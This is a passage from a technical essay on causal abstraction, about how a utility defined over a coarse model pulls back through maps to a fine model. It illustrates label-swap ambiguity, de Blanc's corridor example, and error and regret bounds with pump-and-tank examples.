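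Most of these studies allow only linear maps, which match each variable of the algorithm to certain directions in the network's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function of each layer's activity. They prove that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. There must be countably many possible inputs, and no two may produce the same activity in any layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activity that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

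They then trained such maps. In one experiment, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received four vectors and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. One candidate algorithm worked out both equalities and then compared them, and another worked out only the first before the final step. With linear maps, accuracy for both algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy.

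The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm had a single inner variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the versions with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. Yet non-linear maps fitted to untrained, randomly initialised versions of every size reached 100% accuracy.

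These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A sufficiently flexible map can perform computation that the network doesn't, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences contained names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

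Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided flexible maps and used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, in every way consistent with its activity, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

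As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

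Méloux and colleagues left out interpretations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, because they regarded these as trivial. The exchange does not matter for predicting the network's output, but it reverses preferences when the utility is defined over an inner variable. If all six hidden neurons had labels, each interpretation would have 2⁶ = 64 versions.

These experiments show that maps are far from unique, but none includes a utility, so they don't show how often rival maps would lead to different choices. That depends on which variables the utility is about. In the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, all maps share one fixed reading of the input and the output, so a utility over the output pulls back to the same function under every map. Even for a utility over an inner variable, two exact maps for the same algorithm agree on every ordinary run, because the input determines the variable's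 value, but they can disagree once someone edits the network's activity. An agent that wanted to change the inner variable might then have to change different neurons depending on the map.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control a system. That standard is enough when all the valid maps pull the utility back to the same ranking, but not for the pumps, where the original and inverted maps are equally useful for prediction and control but lead to opposite actions.

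### Anchors and orderings

The most direct remedy is to fix part of the map by looking at the system. The owner of the pumps can see that the tank is full and label that state L = 1. In the two-variable example, once someone has identified which setting is X = 1, the causal link determines which is Y = 1. A map that swapped only the labels of Y would predict a probability of 0.2 where the coarse model has 0.8, an error of 0.6.

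The drawback is that someone must know what a fine state or action means without relying on the map. De Blanc's method meets this requirement because it keeps the agent's sensors and motors fixed while the ontology changes. For variables that nobody can observe directly, an anchor requires labelled examples. Zaghw and colleagues trained several autoencoders, networks that compress an observation into a short code and then reconstruct it, on artificial data generated from known quantities. Training alone didn't show which part of the code held which quantity, so they fitted maps to examples labelled with the true values.

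They then matched the codes of independently trained autoencoders by giving the networks the same observations. After matching, an edit that set one quantity in the reference network had almost the same effect in the others, with a normalised error of at most 0.012. But they included only four of the ten other networks, because the rest had not reconstructed the data accurately enough.

Anchoring the two ends of a system may leave its middle undetermined, as in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. An owner who cares about an inner variable therefore needs an anchor for that variable, or for something that determines it under every intervention the agent might carry out.

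Zennaro and colleagues suggest a different rule, that the map must preserve the order of outcomes. Their outcomes are rewards, which already have an order, so the rule excludes a swap that sends the higher reward to the lower. The swap still satisfies the separate condition of Rubenstein and colleagues that the intervention map preserve order.

Requiring a map to preserve an ordering helps only if the ordering is defined independently of the map. Anyone can measure which state has more water, but which state is better is part of the fine utility that the owner was trying to derive. The requirement can also exclude the right map. If the fine model records the tank with a float switch that reads 1 when the water is low, the correct map has to reverse the order. The requirement doesn't help with the two tanks either, because both maps preserve the ordering.

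### Restricting the class of maps

Another approach is to accept only maps of a certain form, as constructive abstraction does by computing each coarse variable from its own cluster. Zaghw and colleagues illustrate what this rules out with two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, and a change of representation that replaces X₁ with the XOR of the two. In the new representation, "set X₁ to 0" becomes "copy the second variable into the first", which doesn't set a variable to a constant. The abstraction is still exact for these altered interventions, but it is no longer constructive. The restriction excludes maps that mix clusters but allows labels to be swapped within a cluster, so it doesn't rule out the inverted pump map.

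Requiring linear maps has a similar limit. The linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested are rotations and reflections, and a reflection can reverse a direction. These maps seemed more informative than the flexible ones. For the largest language model, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. But a linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. When accuracy fell in the third layer of the small network, linear maps alone couldn't show whether the variable was absent or encoded non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They suggest using linear maps when there is a reason to expect linear encoding.

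Choosing the simplest map doesn't settle the matter either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to discard an otherwise sound alternative. Preferring the identity map to the swap because it is simpler makes the choice depend on which value the fine model's author labelled 1. If the author had chosen the opposite convention, the correct map would be the swap.

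### Adding interventions

Testing more interventions can eliminate rival maps that pass only because few were tested. The easiest case to add is the one with no intervention. Suppose that, in the symmetric two-variable example, X came up 1 on 70% of days instead of half. Setting X to 0 or 1 would still give no evidence against the swap. But with no intervention, the swap would predict that X comes up 1 on 30% of days, an error of 0.4.

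When a symmetry is only approximate, enough data can distinguish the maps. Suppose P(Y = 1) is 0.8 under do(X = 1) and 0.3 under do(X = 0). An experimenter who sets X to 1 then expects Y = 1 in 80% of trials under the identity map and 70% under the swap. If the identity map is correct, it takes about 116 trials on average before the results favour it by 20 to 1.

If the symmetry is exact, no number of trials is enough, and results from machine learning suggest that this ambiguity is hard to avoid. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) studies a learner that has to recover causal variables from data. The learner gets at least two different interventions on each variable, and knows which interventions belong together but not which variable they affect. The paper proves that the learner can then identify the variables up to an equivalence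 class. Zaghw and colleagues describe results of this type as often leaving open the order of the variables and an invertible relabelling of each one, and the label swap is such a relabelling.

One can still break a symmetry by adding a variable to both models. Suppose a fuse blows 20% of the time when both pumps run and never otherwise. If both models include the fuse, the inverted map predicts that it sometimes blows when both pumps are off, so the map's error is at least 0.2. This works only if the new variable responds differently to the two ends of the scale and relabelling it too cannot restore the symmetry. The fuse meets both conditions because it blows at only one setting.

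Joint interventions are often missing from the list. In *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge*, Russo and Somers (2026) consider two researchers who study different causes of the same outcome. One estimates how teacher quality affects adult earnings, and the other estimates the effect of childhood neighbourhood. Each averages over the cause that the other studies. Russo and Somers prove that, under weak conditions, infinitely many shared models are consistent with both findings but give different predictions for changing both causes. For example, better teachers might help most in poor neighbourhoods, most in rich ones, or equally everywhere.

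In the pump example, this can change the decision. Suppose engineers have set only one pump at a time, leaving the other to its coin toss, and found that the tank fills with probability 0.7 when the pump they control is on and 0.3 when it is off. These results fit the coarse model, but also a tank that fills with probability 0.1 + t, 0.5 − t and 0.9 + t when zero, one and two pumps run, for any t between −0.1 and 0.1. The expected utilities are then 1 + 10t, 2 − 10t and 3 + 10t. Running both pumps is best if t = 0, but if t = −0.1 the utilities are 0, 3 and 2, and running one is best. Setting both pumps at once would measure t. It would also test the inverted map, whose error is 2|t|, so any interaction between the pumps would break the symmetry.

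Russo and Somers show that researchers do not need the joint experiment if they can justify assuming that the two effects add up, and if each communicates the full causal response they have identified. They use published estimates to calculate how much better teachers would have to be to offset a disadvantaged neighbourhood. The estimates are that earnings rise by 1.3% for each year with a teacher one standard deviation better, and by 0.5% for each childhood year in a county one standard deviation better. Eighteen years in a county one standard deviation worse would therefore lower earnings by about 9%. Making up that loss would take about seven years with a teacher one standard deviation better, or teachers roughly 0.54 standard deviations better in each of 13 school years. The calculation depends on additivity, which Russo and Somers say researchers should test wherever joint data exist.

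### Acting while several maps remain

Sometimes an agent has to act before anyone has settled which map is right. It could average the pulled-back utilities, judge each action by its worst value under any map, or act only where all the maps agree.

For the label swap with equal weights, averaging gives ½Y + ½(1 − Y) = ½, so every action is worth 0.5 and the agent is indifferent. The same happens with the pumps, where every action is worth 2. Indifference is reasonable if the agent has no idea which map is right, and any evidence favouring one map breaks the tie. If the agent gives the identity map probability w, setting X to 1 is worth 0.2 + 0.6w and setting it to 0 is worth 0.8 − 0.6w, so it sets X to 1 when w exceeds ½.

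The agent still needs a way to choose the weights, and equal weighting depends on whether it counts mappings or algorithms. If an agent gave the same weight to each of the 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found, the algorithm with more mappings would get more total weight, only because it can be mapped onto the network in more ways.

Judging each action by its worst case across the maps requires no weights. With the symmetric label swap, each setting of X is worth 0.2 at worst, while leaving X to its fair coin is worth 0.5 under both maps, so the agent does nothing. But one implausible map can determine the choice. Suppose P(Y = 1) under do(X = 0) is 0.3, a tolerance of 0.1 readmits the swap, and the agent must set X to 0 or 1. In the fine model, setting X to 1 is worth 0.8 under the identity map and 0.2 under the swap, and setting X to 0 is worth 0.3 and 0.7. Under the worst-case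 rule, the agent sets X to 0 because 0.3 is more than 0.2, even though X = 1 is much better under the identity map, the only exact one.

The differences between the three rules are clearer at the site with two tanks. The table gives the expected utility of setting all four pumps when the utility is about tank L, which A and B fill, and when it is about tank M, which C and D fill.

| Pumps running | Utility is about tank L | Utility is about tank M | Average | Worst case |
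|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Running all four pumps is best under both maps, so an agent that acts only where the maps agree would run them all, without needing to know which tank its utility is about. But if there is only enough power for two pumps, the maps no longer agree on a best choice. Averaging gives 2 for any two pumps, and the worst-case rule chooses one pump from each pair. An agent that waits for agreement can't choose, so it needs a default, such as leaving the pumps alone, and that default then matters as much as the maps do.

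With the inverted pump map, such an agent would have no basis for choosing between actions, because whenever one action is better than another under the original map, it is worse under the inverted one. In a neural network, unrestricted maps could agree just as rarely about a utility over inner variables. The rule is most useful after anchors and extra interventions have reduced the rivals to a few.

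An agent that averages can also calculate the value of finding out which map is right. In the pump example, it expects a utility of 2 whatever it does. If it knew the right map, it could get 3 whichever map that was, by running both pumps or by switching both off. Looking at the tank once is therefore worth up to 1, a third of the utility penalty for running a pump.

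## Recognising failure when no exact map exists

For many pairs of models, no map passes the test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* argues that coarse models in science generally fit their fine models only approximately. Its example is the El Niño model of Chalupka and colleagues, which gave informative predictions about sea temperature but did not precisely match the detailed data. A utility can be composed with an inexact map as easily as with an exact one, so the failure won't show up in the calculation.

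### One coarse action with several effects

Suppose pump A is stronger than pump B. The coin tosses stay the same, and the equation for the tank becomes

L = 1 if E₃ ≤ 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B, and 0 otherwise.

The tank now fills with probability 0.7 if A runs alone and 0.3 if B runs alone. The probability is still 0.1 if neither pump runs and 0.9 if both do. The map τ, the coarse model and the utility u = 10L − 3F are unchanged.

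| Fine intervention | Chance of a full tank, fine model | Chance of a full tank, coarse model | Expected u∘τ, fine model | Expected u, coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| do(A = 0, B = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(A = 1, B = 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| do(A = 0, B = 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| do(A = 1, B = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

With no intervention, a single running pump is equally likely to be A or B, so the tank fills in half of those cases and all six coarse states keep their old probabilities. Setting the tank doesn't expose a mismatch either. An engineer who recorded only the number of running pumps and the state of the tank could collect data for years without detecting the mismatch.

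Recording which pump was running would reveal the difference, but only because independent coin tosses control the pumps. In the cancer drug example, records of who took the drug were misleading because wealth affected both treatment and recovery. The reliable test is to run each pump alone. If A fills the tank 70% of the time, it takes about 36 runs on average before the results favour 0.7 over 0.5 by 20 to 1. An engineer who picks a pump at random for each run would measure 0.5 and wrongly confirm the coarse model.

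The value of "run one pump" now depends on the operator. If the operator picks A with probability q, it is worth 4q, which can be anything from 0 to 4. Running neither pump is worth 1 and running both is worth 3, so running one pump is the worst option if q is below 0.25, the best if q is above 0.75, and in between otherwise. The ranking in the fine model is still definite, from best to worst: A alone, both, neither, B alone. An operator who trusts the coarse model runs both pumps and gets 3 when 4 was available.

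Unequal effects don't always change the ranking. If A alone fills the tank with probability 0.5 + d and B alone with probability 0.5 − d, running one pump is worth between 2 − 10d and 2 + 10d. When d is below 0.1, this interval lies strictly between 1 and 3, so the coarse ranking is correct whichever pump the operator picks. A modeller can therefore check a coarse ranking by calculating the lowest and highest values over all realisations of each coarse action and seeing whether the intervals overlap.

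The earlier example with unequal running costs also gave single pumps values of 0 and 4, but there the square commuted and the values differed because the owner's preferences varied within a fibre. In this example the owner has no preference between the pumps, so the difference comes from the map, and checking whether the square commutes distinguishes the two cases.

Coarse observations sometimes hint at the problem. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* describes two companies that offer two cheap insurance plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under the expensive plan and the first cheap plan, but only 10% of the time under the second cheap plan. A data scientist merges the two cheap plans. Of the customers with cheap plans, 80% at the first company have the good one, compared with 20% at the second, so the success rate for cheap plans is 74% at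 the first company and 26% at the second. In the fine model, the company affects claims only through the plan, so in a valid coarse model the two rates would be equal. But a data scientist who didn't know the fine model might conclude that the company affects claims directly. According to the paper, people generally assume that merged values have the same effect, which is hard to verify because the true equations are rarely available.

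Another hint that no exact map exists is that a coarse relationship shifts when only the background frequencies change. If pump A's toss came up 1 on 80% of days, A would be the running pump on 80% of the days when exactly one ran. The tank would then fill on 62% of those days instead of half. The conflicting cholesterol trials described earlier have the same explanation.

Researchers who can't run experiments often rely on an instrument, something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. For example, economists have used people's quarter of birth to estimate how education affects wages. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) examines what such estimates mean when the treatment is a total, such as years of education or calories eaten. In a linear model, the estimate is a weighted sum of the components' effects, where each weight is the instrument's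 effect on that component divided by its effect on the total.

Suppose cheap electricity at night raises the probability that pump A runs by 0.3 and the probability that pump B runs by 0.1. The estimated effect of one more pump on the chance of a full tank is then

(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5.

This is correct for a policy that also adds A and B in a ratio of three to one. The effect is 0.6 if the extra pump is always A and 0.2 if it is always B. Tsao and colleagues conclude that any claim about the effect of a total depends on an assumed distribution over ways of setting its components, even if nobody states it. They find that the instrument gives the right answer in two cases. Either each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total, or the policy is tuned to the instrument, which they consider implausible in practice.

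*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) requires the modeller to state this distribution, which it calls an intervention kernel. Using total cholesterol gives a small error if a researcher prescribes only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, and a larger error if the researcher allows any diet. The coarse pump model has no error if the kernel picks each pump half the time. But an operator who learns that pump A is stronger has a reason to stop picking at random, which would make the coarse model wrong.

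Redrawing the coarse causal graph doesn't help either. Jørgensen and colleagues consider total cholesterol and heart disease under interventions that shift LDL and HDL. The two coarse variables are correlated when nobody intervenes, but an arrow between them in either direction gives an invalid model.

### Fine states that the map does not cover

De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent has a different problem because its goal refers to the movement of atoms. If its new theory contains no atoms, τ is undefined at the new states, so the utility is too. Physicists define temperature in quantum theory through energy and entropy, but someone still has to decide whether that is the quantity the goal was about.

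An agent that can only form hypotheses in terms of atoms would not have this problem, but it could still go wrong. It might fit its observations into the old model as best it could, or become more and more confused. Its utility function would still assign a number to every state of the model, but the model would no longer describe the world well.

A map may also cover most fine states but miss a few, such as the jammed pump mentioned earlier, whose motor runs without moving water. Suppose the pumps are equally strong again, and pump A jams with probability 0.2 whenever someone switches it on. The owner hasn't said whether a jammed pump counts as running.

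| Pumps switched on | Value if a jammed pump counts as running | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| B alone | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The ranking is the same under both readings, so the operator can switch on both pumps without asking the owner. If A jammed 40% of the time, switching on both would be worth 1.4 under the first reading and 2.6 under the second, compared with 2 for B alone, so the best action would depend on what the owner meant. A gap in the map affects the choice only if the available actions are likely enough to lead to the missing states.

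*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines constructive abstraction with partial maps, so some values of the fine variables need not correspond to any coarse value. This is reasonable for an explanation, which can limit its claims to the states it covers. But if an agent maximises a pulled-back utility, its best action may lead outside those states unless someone restricts the agent to them.

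Gaps can also occur in the other direction, when a coarse action has no realisation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* asks what it would mean, under the ideal gas law, to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. With a fixed amount of gas, no arrangement of molecules does this. If a coarse model included the action anyway, maximising a utility that favoured warm gas at a fixed pressure and volume could mean choosing an action that nobody can carry out.

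### When the best map is stochastic

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that a deterministic map, which sends each fine state to a single coarse state, doesn't always exist between two given distributions. For instance, no relabelling of a fair coin's two sides gives a probability of 0.7. Even if a suitable map exists for each intervention separately, exact abstraction needs one map that works for all of them. A stochastic map, such as de Blanc's φ, has more freedom because it can split one state's probability among several states.

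De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, the model moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the symbol, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on the new state. Each motor symbol x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each current state. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

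The map φ is a matrix with a column for each new state, which gives the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they nearly have the same structure, φ should come close to doing so. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not be a true inverse. He then chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible:

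- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action x. This predicts a move in the new model by translating to the old one, moving there and translating back.
- φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ for every action x.
- A₀φ should be close to A₁, so that the old model predicts the right sensor symbols in new states.
- A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

(The printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, which gives matrices of the wrong shape. The conditions here follow de Blanc's description in words.)

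De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. He adds up the divergences for every column of every matrix and searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ with the smallest total.

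In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

No exact map exists here, not even a stochastic one. De Blanc doesn't prove this, but the argument is short. New cell 1 must map to old cell 1, because only these two cells give the sensor reading for a left end. Moving right from there leads to cell 2 in both models, so new cell 2 must map to old cell 2. By the same reasoning, new cells 3 and 4 must map to old cells 3 and 4. But old cell 4 is the right end and new cell 4 isn't, so their sensor readings differ.

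De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making changes that improve the result. It found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. This was the best φ from ten runs:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
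| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end cells map to the end cells, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old inner cells. To translate a utility function, we give each new cell the average of the old utilities, weighted by the new cell's column. The goal of being at the right end has utility 1 in old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. It translates to utility 1 in new cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, the result de Blanc thought most plausible.

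The result is less clear for an agent whose goal is to be in old cell 2. The translated utility is 1 in new cell 2, 0.503 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The agent would still go to new cell 2 if it could. But a goal that was either met or not met can now be partly met, so the agent would give up a guaranteed place in the middle cell for a 60% chance of new cell 2 and a 40% chance of an end. We can't tell from the old goal whether this is right, because old cell 2 was both second from the left and third from the right, and these are different cells in the longer corridor. If the agent only wanted to be away from the ends, all three inner cells would have a utility of about 1, and nothing important would be lost.

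Even for the right-end goal, which carries over unchanged, the old model can no longer be used to plan one step ahead. Suppose the agent moves right from the middle cell. In the new model it reaches cell 4, which has utility 0. If we instead translate the middle cell into the old model and move right there, the agent reaches the right end with probability 0.496, so the old model predicts a utility of about 0.5. The two routes round the square therefore give different utilities.

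De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is fairly accurate when going from old to new and back, which returns the agent to the correct inner cell about 85% of the time. It is less accurate when going from new to old and back, where an agent that starts in the middle cell returns to it with a probability of only 0.276 and each neighbouring cell is a more likely result.

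The corridor looks the same from either end, so a mirror-image map could send the new left end to the old right end, which would make the agent's goal to stand at the left end. De Blanc excludes this map by treating the sensor and motor symbols as fixed features of the agent. Under the mirror-image map, the old model would predict the symbol for "right end" at the new left end, where the agent receives "left end", so the divergence would be infinite. The motor symbols alone would also exclude the map. If the agent could only tell ends from inner cells, moving right from the new left end would take it to an inner cell, but the old model would predict under this map that it stayed put. If someone replaced both the sensors and the motors with new ones whose symbols had no known connection to the old, nothing would exclude the mirror image.

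Colthurst (2013) objected that composing a utility with φ turns a smooth preference about position into a staircase. If each old position covers ten new ones, the utility stays flat and then jumps at every tenth step. This is true of a deterministic map, but with a stochastic map the probabilities can change gradually from one new state to the next, so the averaged utility can too. In the corridor, the values 1, 0.503 and 0 for a goal on the second cell are a small example.

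The same freedom can hide a failure, as in the example of the unequal pumps. Consider a stochastic map that counts the pumps as before. When A runs alone and fills the tank, the map labels the tank full with probability 5/7 and empty otherwise. When B runs alone and the tank stays empty, the map labels it full with probability 2/7 and empty otherwise. All other states keep their true labels. "Full" then has probability 0.5 whichever pump runs alone, so the coarse model is correct for every setting of the pumps and also when there is no intervention. But the expected pulled-back utility is now 2 for either pump, so the agent is indifferent between filling the tank 70% of the time and 30% of the time. The models agree only because the map mislabels the tank. Including do(L = 1) in the test would expose this, because the map would sometimes label the tank empty when the intervention had set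 it to full.

Rischel and Weichwald's framework rules out this trick because its map from fine to coarse states is deterministic. It allows randomness only in how a coarse intervention is carried out. De Blanc's criterion allows random state labels, but its fixed sensor symbols also limit the trick. If one of the sensors showed whether the tank was full, mislabelling the tank would increase the divergence.

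The utility isn't used to choose φ. This prevents an agent from choosing a map that makes its goal easy to achieve, but it also means that the states relevant to the goal get no extra weight. The sum counts every state and action equally, including those the agent will never encounter. Besides large ontologies, de Blanc lists new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths and continuous models as things the method can't yet handle. He imagines programmers writing a utility for one model they understand and translating it automatically to a family of models before switching the agent on. That would require finding a good map for every model in the family, and hill climbing found several local optima even for a corridor of five cells.

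### Coarse quantities with no fixed set of parts

Some coarse variables don't correspond to any fixed group of fine variables. Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, gives the example of a fluid made of colliding particles, which the coarse model describes by the density and momentum at each point in space. If the fine model also lists the mass and momentum at each point, each fluid variable has its own cluster of fine variables. If it lists the position and momentum of each particle instead, the particles that make up the density at a given point change as they move. *Examples of Causal Abstraction* adds that the causal graph also changes over time, because particles interact only when they are close together. A utility over density still pulls back, because the density at a point depends only on which particles are nearby. Interventions are harder to carry over, because fixing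 one particle's position constrains the density there without setting it to a value. Wentworth first offered the fluid as a counterexample to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive, but later found that it isn't a τ-abstraction at all. He replaced it with a model in which a random permutation scrambles which cause affects which outcome, and the coarse model unscrambles them. Every coarse outcome then depends on the same permutation, so the outcomes can't have separate clusters. He thought this was probably a genuine counterexample but had not ruled out some other map that would make the abstraction constructive. Lorenz and Tull point out that the intuition behind the conjecture depends on allowing only interventions that set fine variables to constants. They consider this too narrow for neural networks, where a single meaningful quantity may be spread over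 many neurons.

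## Bounding the loss from an approximate map

An inexact map may still be good enough for making decisions. In the example with unequal pumps, an operator who trusts the coarse model runs both pumps and gets an expected utility of 3, but running pump A alone would give 4. The difference of 1 is the operator's regret, the expected utility lost by choosing with the coarse model instead of the fine one. A bound on regret is useful when we know roughly how far apart the models are but don't know all the fine values needed to calculate regret exactly. To derive a bound, we first use a distance between distributions to bound the error in expected utility, then use that error to bound regret.

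### From a distance to an error in expected utility

For a given admissible intervention, let p be the distribution over coarse states obtained by intervening in the fine model and mapping the result with τ, and let q be the coarse model's own distribution. The consistency error is the distance between p and q, which researchers measure in several ways. Since the expected value of u∘τ in the fine model is the average of u under p, the utility error is the difference between the averages of u under p and q. The derivations below use standard steps in probability theory, worked out here for a pulled-back utility.

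The measure used earlier for the label swap, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event, is called the total variation distance, TV. It also equals half the sum of |p(t) − q(t)| over all coarse states t. Let m and M be the lowest and highest utilities among the states that can occur under p or q, and let c be the midpoint between them. Since p and q each add up to 1, subtracting c from every utility doesn't change the difference between the averages:

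E_p[u] − E_q[u] = Σₜ (p(t) − q(t)) × (u(t) − c)

≤ Σₜ |p(t) − q(t)| × (M − m)/2

= (M − m) × TV(p, q).

Swapping p and q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the utility error is at most the range of u times the total variation distance between them.

When pump A runs alone, the tank fills with probability 0.7 in the fine model and 0.5 in the coarse one, so the distance is 0.2. The utility is either 7 or −3, a range of 10, so the error in expected utility is at most 0.2 × 10 = 2. The actual error is also 2, because the expected utility is 4 in the fine model and 2 in the coarse one. Using the range over all six coarse states, from −6 to 10, would have given a looser limit of 3.2.

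Total variation ignores how different two outcomes are. If the fine model puts 501 litres in the tank for certain and the coarse model 500, the distance is 1, the largest possible. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, takes the size of the difference into account. It needs a distance d between coarse states, and it is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn p into q. Let π(t, t′) be the amount of probability that the cheapest plan moves from t to t′, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of u, the most that utility can change per unit of distance. Then

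E_p[u] − E_q[u] = Σ π(t, t′) × (u(t) − u(t′))

≤ K × Σ π(t, t′) × d(t, t′)

= K × W₁(p, q).

If each litre is worth 0.02, the error in the tank example is at most 0.02. The bound fails for an owner who cares only whether the level reaches 501 litres. The level can take any value and this utility jumps from 0 to 1 at 501 litres, so an arbitrarily small difference in level can cause an error of 1, and no finite K exists. This owner has to use total variation, which is the special case of W₁ in which any two different states are a distance of 1 apart. With that distance, K is the range of u.

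Zennaro and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance, the squared-distance version used earlier to measure the reward discrepancy. It is never smaller than W₁, so it also bounds the utility error, but less tightly. They chose it to replace the Jensen–Shannon distance of an earlier definition because it bounds the difference between expected values. The Jensen–Shannon distance also bounds that difference if the range of u is known. This distance is the square root of the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from their even mixture.

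The link is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result by which total variation is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured with natural logarithms. Applying it to each half of the Jensen–Shannon formula shows that total variation is at most √2 times the Jensen–Shannon distance. For pump A running alone, the five measures give these limits:

| Measure | Distance | Limit on the utility error |
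|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wasserstein-1, between utilities | 2 | 2 |
| Wasserstein-2, between utilities | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Kullback–Leibler, of p from q | 0.082 | 2.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.145 | 2.05 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is less reliable than this table suggests. If a pipe bursts on one day in a million and the coarse model gives burst pipes zero probability, the divergence is infinite and gives no bound on the loss, although the total variation distance is only one in a million. The Jensen–Shannon distance stays finite in such cases.

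### Approximate abstraction, context by context

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern define approximate abstraction in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* by comparing states instead of distributions. For each context, they measure how far apart the coarse states at the end of the two routes round the square are, using a distance the modeller chooses. In the deterministic version, the error is the largest such distance over all contexts and interventions, with the map between contexts chosen to make that error as small as possible. In the probabilistic version, they average over contexts but still take the worst intervention.

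Their paper doesn't discuss utilities, but its probabilistic error also limits the utility error. Pairing up states context by context is one way of moving probability from p to q, so the average distance between paired states is at least W₁. If the probabilistic error is α, the utility error is therefore at most K × α. For the unequal pumps, let the distance between coarse states be the difference in F plus the difference in L, which makes K equal to 10. When A runs alone, the two routes disagree only if E₃ is between 0.5 and 0.7, so the probabilistic error is 0.2 and the limit on the utility error is again 2.

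The measure can be too pessimistic. With no intervention, the two routes give different results for the tank in 10% of contexts, even though the overall distributions are identical. In half of those contexts the tank is full in the fine model but not in the coarse one, and in the other half the reverse is true, so the expected utilities are equal.

The limit on utility error also depends on the choice of distance. The paper describes a researcher who has no interest in gender and gives it zero weight when comparing states. The limit fails if the utility depends on a zero-weight variable, because u can then change while the distance stays at zero. For example, an owner who pays 3 for each running pump can't use a distance that compares only the tanks. One way to avoid this is to use the difference in utility as the distance, which makes K equal to 1.

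Fine models are usually approximations too. Suppose the coarse model is an exact abstraction of a fine model whose states are within α of those of a more accurate model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern prove that the coarse model's error relative to the accurate model is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between corresponding states. Adding up pumps never increases the distance between states, so k is at most 1 for the pumps. A map that turned one day's output into a yearly total would multiply any error by 365.

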